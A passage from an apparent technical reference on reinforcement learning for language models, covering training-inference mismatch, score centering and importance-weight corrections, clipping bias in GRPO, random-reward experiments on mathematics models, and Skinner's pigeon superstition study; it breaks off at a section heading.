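In the terminal experiment, the model was sometimes trained on rollouts from an older version of itself. The proof that an irrelevant action gets zero credit on average holds only when the rollouts come from the exact policy being updated. If they come from a slightly different policy, the average is usually not zero, and training can steadily change how often the agent writes the notes file even though the file doesn't affect the return.

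### Two copies of one model

Large training systems keep two copies of a language model. The sampler, which runs on software built for fast text generation, produces rollouts. The trainer computes gradients and updates the weights, and the system then copies the new weights to the sampler. Engineers call any difference between the two copies' probabilities the training-inference mismatch.

The sampling and training copies of the model can give different results even when their weights are identical. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) attributes this to differences in how the sampler and trainer implement the same calculations. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) point out in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that rounding alone is enough. In one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3, but 0.5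 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. The sampler generates one token at a time while the trainer processes whole responses, so the two can add the same numbers in different orders.

Engineers often quantize the sampler to save time and memory, storing its numbers in 8 or even 4 bits while the trainer usually keeps 16. This widens the gap between the two models. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, a small rounding error can also change which ones the token uses.

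Many systems also generate rollouts while the trainer is updating, so that neither has to wait, and the rollouts then come from older weights. Marek and Ryabinin note that this is worst for tasks such as coding, where some episodes finish in minutes and others last hours or days. The trainer may have made many updates by the time a long episode ends, and different parts of the episode may come from different versions of the model.

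### A constant reward that moves the policy

Let p be the trainer's probability of writing the notes file and p′ the sampler's. The trainer computes the score, which is still 1 − p when the agent writes the file and −p when it does not. But the agent now writes the file with probability p′, so the expected score is

p′(1 − p) − (1 − p′)p = p′ − p

If the return is always 1 and there is no baseline, the expected credit for an action is p′ − p, where p′ is the action's probability under the sampling model and p is its probability under the trained model. This is zero only if the two models give the action the same probability.

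Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, A and B, and earns a reward of 1 either way. The trainer gives each token a probability of 0.50, while the sampler gives A 0.52 and B 0.48. Choosing A raises the logit of A by 0.5 and choosing B lowers it by 0.5, in units of the learning rate. The average change in A's logit is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = +0.02, so training favours A even though both tokens earn the same reward.

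A mismatch of this size is ordinary. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured mismatch as the average difference between the log-probabilities that the sampler and the trainer give to the sampler's tokens. It was 0.0008 for an unquantized sampler with a 7-billion-parameter model, the same as in the example, and between 0.56 and 0.68 for three samplers quantized in every layer. These averages measure the size of the error but not its direction. If a sampler's errors favour a habit in some situations and disfavour it in others, their effects on it partly cancel.

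### Mean reward times expected score

Marek and Ryabinin split the expected update into two terms. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so for any token, given the text before it,

expected update = mean reward × expected score + covariance of reward and score

For the notes file, with Q₁ and Q₀ as the expected returns with and without it and R̄ as the mean return, this becomes

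expected credit = R̄(p′ − p) + p′(1 − p′)(Q₁ − Q₀)

If the copies agree, the first term vanishes and the second is the formula from the start of this reference. If the file is irrelevant, only the first term remains. Marek and Ryabinin call this term "drift", but it is a systematic bias, not a chance movement. When the mean return is positive, it moves the trainer's probabilities towards the sampler's, as if the trainer were learning to imitate the sampler's output.

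If the sampler's logit is higher than the trainer's by a small amount d, then p′ − p is about p(1 − p)d, and this bias equals the credit for an action that raises the return by R̄ × d. In the example d is 0.08, so if the agent succeeded half the time, the mismatch would favour A as strongly as if choosing A raised the success rate by four percentage points.

Subtracting a baseline b from the reward changes the average update when the sampling model and the trained model differ, because the mean reward R̄ becomes R̄ − b. When the two models are the same, a baseline changes only the noise in the update.

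### Why refreshing the sampler compounds the error

If the sampler stayed fixed, the bias in the example would raise p from 0.50 to 0.52 and then stop, because the two models would agree. In a real system, the sampler receives the new weights, and the same rounding or quantization raises its probability above the trainer's again. If the sampler's logit is always 0.08 above the trainer's and the learning rate is 0.01, p rises from 0.50 to 0.90 in about 17,000 updates. The reward does not counteract this rise because it does not depend on the action.

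Marek and Ryabinin tested the effect of refreshing the sampler by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They slightly changed the sampler's weights and compared training with a sampler they never refreshed to training with one they refreshed after every step. Rewards of 1 and 0 gave stable training with the fixed sampler. With the refreshed sampler, these rewards gave the least stable training of the reward schemes tested, and subtracting the group mean gave the most stable.

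The pattern reversed for the fixed sampler, which was unstable whenever some rewards were negative. They attribute this instability to a different cause, namely that negative rewards can push the log-probability of a fixed response down without limit.

The gap between the sampler and the trainer may also grow during training. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*, trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with GRPO and found that the gap kept widening even though the system synchronised the weights at every step. They argue that the biased updates push the model towards weights that make the gap larger.

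The table compares the bias in the two-token example with chance drift. It assumes a learning rate of 0.01, a return of 1 without a baseline, and a sampler that stays 0.02 ahead of the trainer. The entries are changes in the logit:

| Updates | Bias | Standard deviation of chance drift, 1 rollout per update | Standard deviation of chance drift, 512 rollouts per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
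| 625 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.006 |
| 2,500 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

The bias grows in proportion to the number of updates, while chance drift grows with the square root of that number. Averaging over 512 rollouts makes chance drift about 23 times smaller but leaves the bias unchanged, so the bias exceeds the chance drift by the second update. With Adam, a weight whose gradient is mostly bias moves by nearly the full learning rate at each update, however small the mismatch.

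A habit that returns when training is repeated may come from the sampler's error rather than the reward. If that error favours writing the notes file, the habit will grow in most runs that use the same sampler, just as it would if the reward favoured it. Repeating the training with the same reward and a more exact sampler would help to separate the two explanations.

### What group comparison leaves in place

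GRPO and similar methods subtract the group's mean return, so the average advantage at the start of an episode is zero. A mismatch therefore adds no bias to an irrelevant opening action, because the first term of the split is this average times p′ − p.

Later in the episode the average advantage is usually not zero. Suppose the agent fixes a bug in half of its attempts, but in 90 percent of the attempts where it has already found the faulty line. From that point the average advantage is 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4. If the sampler is 0.02 more likely than the trainer to take some irrelevant action there, the action gets an average credit of 0.4 × 0.02 = +0.008. After an early mistake that leaves a 10 percent chance of success, the same action gets −0.008. Marek and Ryabinin stress that this happens whether or not the token affects the reward.

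If the agent faces the choice equally often in both situations and one logit controls it, the two pushes cancel. But many choices come up more often in one situation than in the other. For example, the choice of whether to rerun a test that has already passed comes up mostly when the agent is close to succeeding. With p at one half, a credit of 0.008 each time equals the credit the action would get if it raised the success rate by 3.2 percentage points.

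A critic that predicted the success rate exactly at every step would remove this bias, because the average advantage would be zero everywhere. Real critics make errors, so some of the bias would remain.

### Importance weights and score centering

Importance sampling, the standard correction, multiplies each action's credit by the action's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the sampling model. In the two-token example, token A gets a weight of 0.50/0.52, or about 0.96, and token B gets 0.50/0.48, or about 1.04. With these weights, the average credit is exactly zero.

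The weights become large when the sampler rarely takes an action that is more likely under the trainer. Suppose the trainer writes the notes file with probability 0.01 and the sampler with probability 0.001. When the sampler does write the file, that action gets a weight of 10. With a return of 1 and no baseline, the credit then has about ten times the variance it would have if the trainer had produced the rollouts, so chance drift is about three times as large.

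In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the importance weights for a trained mixture-of-experts model. Their upper bound on the gradient's squared error was more than twenty times as high with exact weights as with no weights, because the two copies of the model disagreed sharply on a few tokens.

Engineers therefore restrict the weights, which brings back some of the bias. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, the average credit is:

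| Correction | Average credit for writing the file |
|---|---|
| None | −0.0090 |
| Exact weights | 0 |
| Weights capped at 2 | −0.0079 |
| Tokens with weights outside 0.5 to 5 dropped | −0.0099 |

A cap of 2 leaves 88 percent of the bias. Dropping the token leaves slightly more bias than no correction, because the update then sees only the rollouts without a file. (These are the usual settings for both methods, but this example has an unusually large mismatch.)

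Marek and Ryabinin's alternative, score centering, subtracts the sampler's expected score from every score. For the notes file, the expected score is p′ − p, so the corrected score is

(y − p) − (p′ − p) = y − p′

The corrected update compares the agent's choice with the sampling model's probabilities. In the two-token example, A gets +0.48 and B gets −0.52, so the average is 0.52 × 0.48 − 0.48 × 0.52 = 0, though ordinary chance drift remains. The correction is the same whichever token the sampler chose, so it never multiplies a rare token's credit by a large number.

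Score centering changes how fast the policy learns useful actions, because the covariance term still uses the sampler's probabilities. If the notes file were useful in the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.001, its average credit would be about a tenth of the correct value. Marek and Ryabinin therefore recommend combining the two methods when the trainer can move far from the sampler. They weight each score and then subtract the sampler's average weighted score, so a constant reward has no average effect even if the weights are capped.

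The calculation needs the sampler's probabilities for all possible next tokens, of which there are about 152,000 in the models used. Storing them for 1,024 rollouts of 32,000 tokens would take about 20 terabytes. Storing only the 128 most likely tokens and estimating the rest from the trainer's probabilities gave the same results as the full calculation and added less than 1 percent to the running time.

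*s³* (2026), a paper on training groups of cooperating agents, describes a system that combines an 8-bit sampler with rollouts up to four updates old and drops tokens with extreme weights. The researchers added score centering because dropping those tokens caused a bias that compounded during training.

### Experiments with deliberately bad samplers

Marek and Ryabinin compared the corrections using REINFORCE with group-mean baselines, groups of eight rollouts and plain gradient descent. In one experiment, they trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown and added a random offset, fixed throughout training, to the sampler's weights. They tried three offset sizes, with three runs per method. Training with importance weights capped at 2 was stable with the smallest offset but collapsed at about step 180 with the middle one and about step 40 with the largest. With the largest offset,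 only the methods that included score centering trained stably.

They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, on mathematics problems for 800 steps. Each step used 128 responses of up to 1,024 tokens. They made the sampler coarser in three stages, partly by reducing the precision of its cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. The table gives the training accuracy in percent:

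| Sampler | No correction | Importance weights capped at 2 | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | 58 | about the same | about the same |
| 4-bit floating-point cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51 | 52 |
| 8-bit integers, 4-bit integer cache | below 5 | 12 | 30 |

Training accuracy is measured on the sampler's own answers, so a coarser sampler may lower it even if the trainer has learned as much. Comparing methods within a row is therefore more informative than comparing rows. Score centering and capped weights had three to five runs each in the two lower rows, but every method in the top row had only one.

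The researchers report that they struggled to find natural mismatches large enough to separate the best methods within a few GPU-hours. They therefore exaggerated the mismatch and treated the results as a stand-in for longer training with a milder one. This is reasonable if the bias accumulates as the theory predicts, but the experiments do not test that over longer training. The researchers also note that earlier reports disagree about how unstable training is. One team found that training with 8-bit samplers was stable with importance weights alone, while Microsoft's team saw runs diverge with a 16-bit sampler despite efforts to minimise the mismatch.

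Yu, Wang and colleagues tested samplers closer to those engineers might use. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 200 steps with rewards of 1 and 0, using either REINFORCE without a baseline or GRPO. The samplers were a version of the model that used 8-bit numbers except in its first and last layers, a 4-bit version, and a version with random noise in its weights. REINFORCE failed with all three, losing 63, 59 and 21 percentage points of accuracy respectively. GRPO failed with the 4-bit and noisy samplers but not with the 8-bit one. This difference is consistent with the fact that REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies the expected score by a mean reward that is always positive.

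They also retrained each method with score centering, using one sampler that had made that method fail. Accuracy was 61 points higher for REINFORCE at step 100 and 16.5 points higher for GRPO at step 200. A control that calculated the correction without applying it still failed. Each configuration had only one run. Neither method measurably improved the model by step 100 even with an ordinary sampler, so the experiment tests whether mismatch does damage but not how well the methods learn.

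These experiments measured accuracy and collapse, but none tracked how often the model took an action that doesn't affect the outcome. The prediction that a mismatch makes such actions more or less common therefore rests on the derivation alone.

### Rollouts from older weights

With a quantized sampler, the error comes from the sampler's arithmetic and tends to have the same direction in every run. With older weights, it comes from the updates the trainer has made since those weights were copied. Suppose chance has raised the trainer's probability of writing the notes file to 0.55 while the sampler still uses 0.50. The bias is then the average advantage times −0.05. It pushes the probability back towards 0.50 if the average advantage is positive, and further away if it is negative. Because chance can move the probability either up or down, the direction of the bias can differ between runs.

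Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two sources with a 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown. The error of an 8-bit sampler stayed nearly constant over 40 steps. When they kept the sampler at its initial weights instead, the error grew by a factor of about a hundred. The table gives the average accuracy of three runs in percent:

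| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Sampler with initial weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance weights capped at 2 | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model scored 8.2 percent before training and 46.5 percent after training without a deliberate mismatch between the sampling model and the trained model. Score centering was enough to handle the constant error of the 8-bit sampler. It did much worse when the sampler used old weights, because the covariance term then uses probabilities that are increasingly out of date.

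Importance weights also fail once the trained model has moved too far from the sampling model. Li and colleagues tracked the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted tokens that would give an equally noisy average. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it fell below half the batch at step 11, and from then on training with capped weights diverged from normal training. That run ended at 0.5 percent accuracy, compared with 57.6 percent when the sampler was kept up to date. A method that combined capped weights with centering, and updated the sampler whenever the effective sample size fell below half the batch, reached 51.9 percent.

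*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) gives evidence on how the movement adds up when rollouts come from older weights. In the settings where training collapsed, the paper recorded the collapse after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, 64 at half that rate, 160 at a fifth and 320 at a tenth. The learning rate times the number of updates was the same each time.

At a tenth of the learning rate, a random walk would need 100 times as many updates to move as far, rather than 10 times as many, which means 3,200 updates instead of 320. The researchers trained one setting with three random seeds, and all three runs collapsed at the same recorded points. They recorded collapse only when the sampler received new weights, so the times are approximate. A genuine reward gradient also adds up in proportion to the number of updates, so the timing is evidence against chance drift as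 the cause of the collapse but does not show that the bias term alone caused it.

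## Random rewards for mathematics models: training when nothing is relevant

If a training program sets each reward by flipping a coin instead of checking the answer, every action is outcome-irrelevant, because the expected return is the same whether the model reasons correctly, makes a mistake or writes a notes file. Training still changes the model through chance drift and any bias in the algorithm. In 2025, researchers trained a mathematics model this way, and its score on a standard test rose by more than 20 percentage points. Other teams have since run similar experiments and disagree about the cause.

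### Zero credit for right and wrong answers alike

Suppose each rollout earns a reward of 1 with probability one half, regardless of its content. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, and every rollout has the same chance of reward, so each rollout's advantage averages zero, and so does the credit of every word in it. Sampler mismatch adds no bias either, because the average advantage is zero at every point in the response.

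Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. If the rewards are independent of the prompts, the responses and everything earlier in training, and no other training decision uses the answer key, then replacing the key with any other, even one in which every answer is wrong, leaves the distribution of training runs unchanged. Training can therefore favour correct answers only by favouring habits that happen to produce them.

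*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, describes the same limit with a formula. When a checker's errors are random, they multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate. A checker that accepts 30 percent of answers at random rewards 30 percent of wrong answers and rejects 70 percent of right ones, so the signal is zero. The survey lists one study of code and one of mathematics in which the model learned nothing when the signal was zero.

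For the notes file, rewarding by a fair coin flip is exactly as noisy as rewarding by a real test that the agent passes half the time, since the return has variance 0.25 in both cases. Coin flips remove the real effect of useful actions but keep the noise, so they roughly show how far a model can move by chance in ordinary training.

### A test score that rises anyway

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that had already learned from a large amount of mathematics. They trained it with GRPO in groups of 16 rollouts and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. It solved 49.4 percent of them before training. The table gives the gain after 300 steps, in percentage points:

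| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards given with probability 0.7, 0.3 or 0.001, instead of 0.5, also led to gains of about 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, while a probability of 0 changed nothing. At 0.001, only about 1.6 percent of groups contain any reward, or roughly one group in each batch of 64 prompts. If the researchers trained with Adam, as is usual, its rescaling would help explain how so little noise could change the model so much.

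Other models responded much less. A smaller mathematics model from the same family (1.5 billion parameters) improved only after about 100 steps. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the coin flip. OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct rewards, and Meta's Llama models mostly stayed the same or got worse with rewards unrelated to correctness.

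Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model's use of Python code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65 percent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. It was right in 60.9 percent of the answers with code and 28.0 percent of those without. After training with coin-flip rewards, 95.6 percent of its answers contained code.

Writing code affects accuracy but not a coin-flip reward, so in training it is as irrelevant as the notes file. If answers with code and answers without it had each stayed as accurate as before, the extra code would have raised the score from 49.4 to about 59.5 percent, a little under half of the gain. This estimate is rough, because the model may choose code for easier problems. But the untrained model's score rose by 15 points when the researchers made it begin every answer with a sentence announcing that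 it would use Python, so writing code does seem to help. They also found that training made the model repeat itself less.

This explains why more code would raise the score, but not why a habit with zero average credit became more common. In a single run, chance could have caused the increase. Shao and colleagues suggested that a detail of GRPO favours habits that are already common.

### How clipping works

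GRPO takes this detail, called clipping, from PPO. Shao and colleagues collected 1,024 rollouts at a time and used them for eight successive updates of 128 rollouts each. The model changes after the first update, so the program then gives each token an importance weight r, the ratio of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. Without clipping, the program maximizes r × A, where A is the rollout's advantage, and the average update with coin-flip rewards is still zero.

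Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has moved more than a set fraction, here 20 percent. A token with a positive advantage gets no push once r exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage gets none once r falls below 0.8. During the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

When a coin flip decides the reward, positive and negative advantages balance until clipping takes effect. Clipping removes the positive pushes on a token whose ratio is above 1.2, so its probability falls on average, and the negative pushes on a token whose ratio is below 0.8, so its probability rises. Clipping therefore pulls each token back towards the probability it had when the model wrote the rollouts.

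Clipping restricts increases in probability more for unlikely tokens than for likely ones. As Shao and colleagues point out, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping blocked its rise, which is impossible. A token that starts at 0.02 reaches its limit at 0.024.

Suppose that the model writes code with probability 0.85 and prose with probability 0.15, that a single token makes the choice, and that chance moves these probabilities during the first few updates. With a fair coin and groups of 16, the average credit for writing code in the next update is:

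| Probability of code now | Ratio for code | Ratio for prose | Average credit for code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.76 | 2.33 | +0.22 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.33 | −0.02 |

Real probabilities move much less within one batch, and these numbers only make the effect visible. When code has become less common, clipping acts on both tokens and pushes code back up strongly. When code has become more common, clipping acts only on prose and pushes code down weakly. Averaged over many batches, the common option gains. This is systematic bias, and it should recur in most runs. (The calculation assumes that a rollout's advantage is independent of how far the model has already moved, which can fail if the program uses the same rollouts more than once.)

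### Does clipping explain the gain?

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by removing the clipping in several ways. With clipping, the model's average token probability and the share of answers with code both rose during coin-flip training. Without it, neither showed the same rise.

They then repeated the runs without clipping, using several random seeds. When they deleted the clipping from the code, the results varied widely. Some runs reached high accuracy, but the average gain was not meaningful. They suggested that noise from groups of 16 rollouts may accidentally reinforce a useful way of reasoning in some runs, which is chance drift in a habit that affects the test score.

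They also avoided clipping by making only one update per batch, so that every ratio stays at 1. Those runs stayed within a narrow range, but they made one eighth as many updates, which by itself reduces the typical distance a random walk drifts by a factor of about 2.8.

The abstract of the February 2026 revision keeps the clipping explanation. Shao and colleagues add that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models, but that these gains "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

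Chen, Li and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025). They used the same model, training problems, learning rate and group size, but added the standard instruction to put the final answer in a box. In their repeated runs, accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. Clipping affected about 0.1 percent of tokens, and never more than 0.2 percent.

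Chen and colleagues also argue from theory that clipping gives no useful learning signal. When a fair coin sets the rewards, swapping all the 1s and 0s gives an equally likely set of rewards and reverses the sign of every advantage. The advantages are therefore symmetric around zero, which is a stronger property than averaging zero. They then bound how much upper clipping changes the training objective. With their settings, the objective without clipping is on average at least 17 times as large as that change.

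That ratio is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it looks. The larger part is noise with mean zero, while the smaller part could push in the same direction every time. A steady push 1/17 the size of the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 290 (17²) independent rollouts, and one batch in these experiments has 1,024. The bound also compares values of the objective, but training updates the weights using its gradient. The experiments are therefore better evidence against the clipping explanation, although their results conflict with those of Shao's team.

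### Entropy without a reward signal

Chen and colleagues found that clipping had a more regular effect on entropy, which measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the possible responses. With coin-flip rewards, the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Entropy can have a trend even when no action has one. For two options with probabilities β and 1 − β, Chen and colleagues show that the average change in entropy in one unclipped update is approximately proportional to

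−[1 + (1 − 2β) log(β / (1 − β))]

This expression is negative when β lies between about 0.176 and 0.824, and positive outside that range. An evenly split policy therefore becomes more decisive on average, and a lopsided one becomes less so. The paper's derivation uses an update that resembles the natural policy gradient, but the curvature of entropy as a function of the logit gives the same expression for the plain gradient. If the agent writes a notes file 10 percent of the time, the entropy of that choice would rise on average, which fits the earlier result that the average probability of writing the file rises slightly.

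Falling entropy in every run is therefore poor evidence that the reward favours some behaviour. Entropy also did not predict accuracy, which improved in some runs where entropy rose and in others where it fell.

Chen and colleagues offer another account of which models benefit. Suppose n of the G rollouts in a group are correct. Correct rewards would give those rollouts a total advantage of n(G − n)/G before any division, while coin-flip rewards would give them zero on average. They call the difference "damage" and argue that it is smaller for strong models. With groups of 16, the damage is 4 when eight rollouts are correct and 1.75 when 14 are.

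The formula also gives 1.75 when only two are correct, so it does not by itself favour strong models over weak ones. It measures how much the model loses compared with training on correct rewards, and a small loss does not explain why accuracy should rise above its starting point.

Another model, a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also improved with coin-flip rewards. Without clipping, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent within 100 steps, but its gradients exploded at around step 150 and its performance dropped sharply.

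### Memorized problems and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that the Qwen models' training data included the MATH-500 test problems. They gave each model the first 60 percent of each problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6 percent of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8 percent. Qwen also gave the correct answer to 53.6 percent of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4 percent for Llama. On LiveMathBench, a newer test, neither model completed any problem exactly.

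To avoid memorized problems, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic expressions and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards gave steady improvement. Coin-flip rewards made training highly unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. Shao's team found a similar pattern. Coin-flip rewards raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, by 10.2 points. On the 2025 AIME, written after the models' release, every reward except the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

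Contamination can explain why the model had memorized answers to recover on MATH-500, but not why random rewards would help it recover them, because a coin flip rewards memorized and mistaken answers at the same rate.

The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, the fixed text that marks who is speaking, sharply reduces the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. Much of the apparent gain from training then only restores the score the model gets without the template. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by Shao's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as coin-flip training did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticize several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, on related grounds, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the untrained one when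 the untrained one is given ordinary prompt improvements.

Oertell and colleagues published the most sceptical replication in 2025. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's team attributed the gains to quirks of the algorithm and the evaluation, and in their own experiments coin-flip training did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Their setup differed in that they limited responses to 1,024 tokens, trained on different problems, halved the batch size and used a learning rate of 10⁻⁷ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

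The lower learning rate would weaken both chance drift and clipping bias. To move the model as far as at the original rate, chance drift would need about 25 times as many updates, and a steady push would need about five times as many. Clipping would also act less often, because the ratios would stay closer to 1. The failure to find a gain is therefore weak evidence against either explanation at the original settings.

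### The same coin flips for two different models

Mao and colleagues compared two models trained with the same random rewards. Both were checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters. One came from the end of pre-training on general text, and the other came after another 5 billion tokens of a more selective mixture. The task was newly generated arithmetic word problems, on which the earlier checkpoint scored 2.5 percent and the later one 13.5 percent.

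They collected responses from each checkpoint, assigned rewards by coin flip, and trained both checkpoints on exactly the same responses and rewards. They repeated this 16 times for each combination, with 500 updates per run. In the table, the last column is calculated from their published means and maxima. It gives the average gain of the other 15 runs after removing the best one:

| Responses from | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Best final accuracy | Mean gain | Mean gain without the best run |
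|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 9.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 80.0 | +4.5 | +0.4 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 14.0 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 57.0 | +13.7 | +11.7 |

The second row is the clearest example of chance drift in these experiments. One of its 16 runs gained 66.5 points, which accounts for nearly all of the mean gain. All 16 started from the same model and followed the same procedure, so the differences between them came from the coin flips and other random choices.

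The fourth row is different because most of the gain remains without the best run. Zero average credit does not predict a gain this large, but it does not strictly rule one out. Drift with no trend in the logit can still raise the average of a probability that starts well below one half, as it does for the notes file.

A rough calculation suggests that drift with no trend is not enough to explain the rise in mean accuracy from 13.5 to 27 percent. If accuracy behaved like a single probability whose logit drifted this way, a standard deviation of 1 in the logit would raise the mean only to about 17 percent. Reaching 27 percent would take a standard deviation of about 2.5, and about one run in five would then finish above 57 percent. None of the 16 runs did, and the chance of that would be about 3 percent. Real accuracy depends on many logits, so this calculation does not rule out chance, but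 a bias shared by most of the runs is a plausible alternative.

Mao and colleagues argue against Chen's explanation by comparing the two checkpoints. Both models received the same responses with the same accidental rewards, so the accuracy of the responses cannot explain why the later model gained more. They conclude that the effect of random rewards depends on abilities that the model already has but does not fully use. The gains on newly generated problems are also evidence that memorization of test questions is not the whole explanation.

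### Random words in the prompt

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the model needs a real question. They took a checkpoint from later in the same training stage, which scored 20.5 percent, and replaced every training question with random tokens. In one condition, they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and give a final number. In the other, the prompt contained only random tokens. Each condition had 32 seeds.

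The best run with the instruction reached 68.5 percent accuracy, while every accuracy recorded during training without it was between 14.5 and 23 percent. Both conditions had the same number of seeds, so comparing their best runs is a fair test of how widely the results spread, but not of the average.

Chance drift offers a simple explanation. An update changes the probability of what the model wrote. A model given the instruction writes something like a mathematical solution even to a nonsense question, so random rewards can strengthen or weaken its problem-solving habits. A model given only random tokens probably writes other things, and its mathematical habits then change only through weights that also produce that text.

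### Why the best seed misleads

Some of the most striking numbers in these experiments are the best of several runs, and the best run stands out by chance alone. If scores are normally distributed, the best is on average about 1.0 standard deviations above the mean with 4 runs, 1.4 with 8 and 2.1 with 32. A training method with no average effect will therefore produce an impressive best run if its results vary widely and researchers run it enough times.

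For their main example checkpoints, Mao and colleagues ran four seeds with correct rewards and eight with coin flips, so comparing the best run of each would slightly favor the coin flips. They formally measure a model's response by its expected gain, which they estimate with the mean over seeds. The results are more mixed when judged by the means than by the best runs.

At the checkpoint that started at 13.5 percent, ordinary coin-flip training, in which the current model generates new responses, gave a mean gain of 26.8 points over eight runs. Four runs reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent, so, given the mean, the other four changed by an average of between −6 and +4 points. The runs differed so much that the standard error of the mean is about 10 points.

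Mao and colleagues examined twelve checkpoints from this stage of training. The mean gain from coin-flip rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. A researcher who tested only one checkpoint could therefore conclude that random rewards work well or that they do harm, depending on which one they chose.

### Where the average gain comes from

Any policy trained on noise should give different results across seeds, but researchers disagree about why average performance sometimes rises as well. Clipping does introduce bias, but one team found that it produces the gain, while another found that training often did better without it. Memorization and a poor starting prompt can both make a recovery on MATH-500 look like learning, but these explanations do not apply in the same way to OLMo 2 on new arithmetic problems.

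Mao and colleagues describe when the gains appear but leave the mechanism for future work. They suggest that the model may only learn to choose its words better, which would produce correct answers more reliably without adding any knowledge.

A clearer test would use one update per batch, so that clipping has no effect, with dozens of seeds and every final score published. If as many runs got worse as got better, chance drift would be enough to explain the results. If most runs improved, some bias other than clipping would have to be the cause. The median run would be more informative than the best run or the mean, because a single lucky run cannot change it much.

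## Useless habits in pigeons, game agents and reasoning text: was it chance?

In the coin-flip experiments, the researchers set the rewards themselves, so they knew that no habit could affect the reward. Usually, someone notices a strange habit in an animal or a trained agent, sees no use for it, and has to work out where it came from. Psychologists attributed such habits to chance decades before anyone trained a language model.

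### Pigeons fed on a timer

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner kept pigeons at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into place for five seconds at regular intervals, such as every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting how often each occurred. One bird turned counter-clockwise, one thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and one tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements towards the floor.

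Skinner proposed that a bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when food arrives. The next food is then more likely to arrive during the same movement, which strengthens the movement again. A few coincidences can therefore build a habit that lasts through many repetitions without food.

This resembles the committal behaviour described earlier, in which a few early samples can determine which action a policy settles on. If the habit a bird acquires depends on chance, birds in identical cages should often acquire different habits.

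Skinner's six birds had five different habits, which fits this prediction. He also repeated the process with one bird that had learned to hop from side to side. When he stopped the food, it hopped more than 10,000 times before nearly stopping. The hopping came back when the food resumed. He then stopped the food again until the hopping died out, and this time the bird took up walking around the cage.

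### Did the birds' habits differ?

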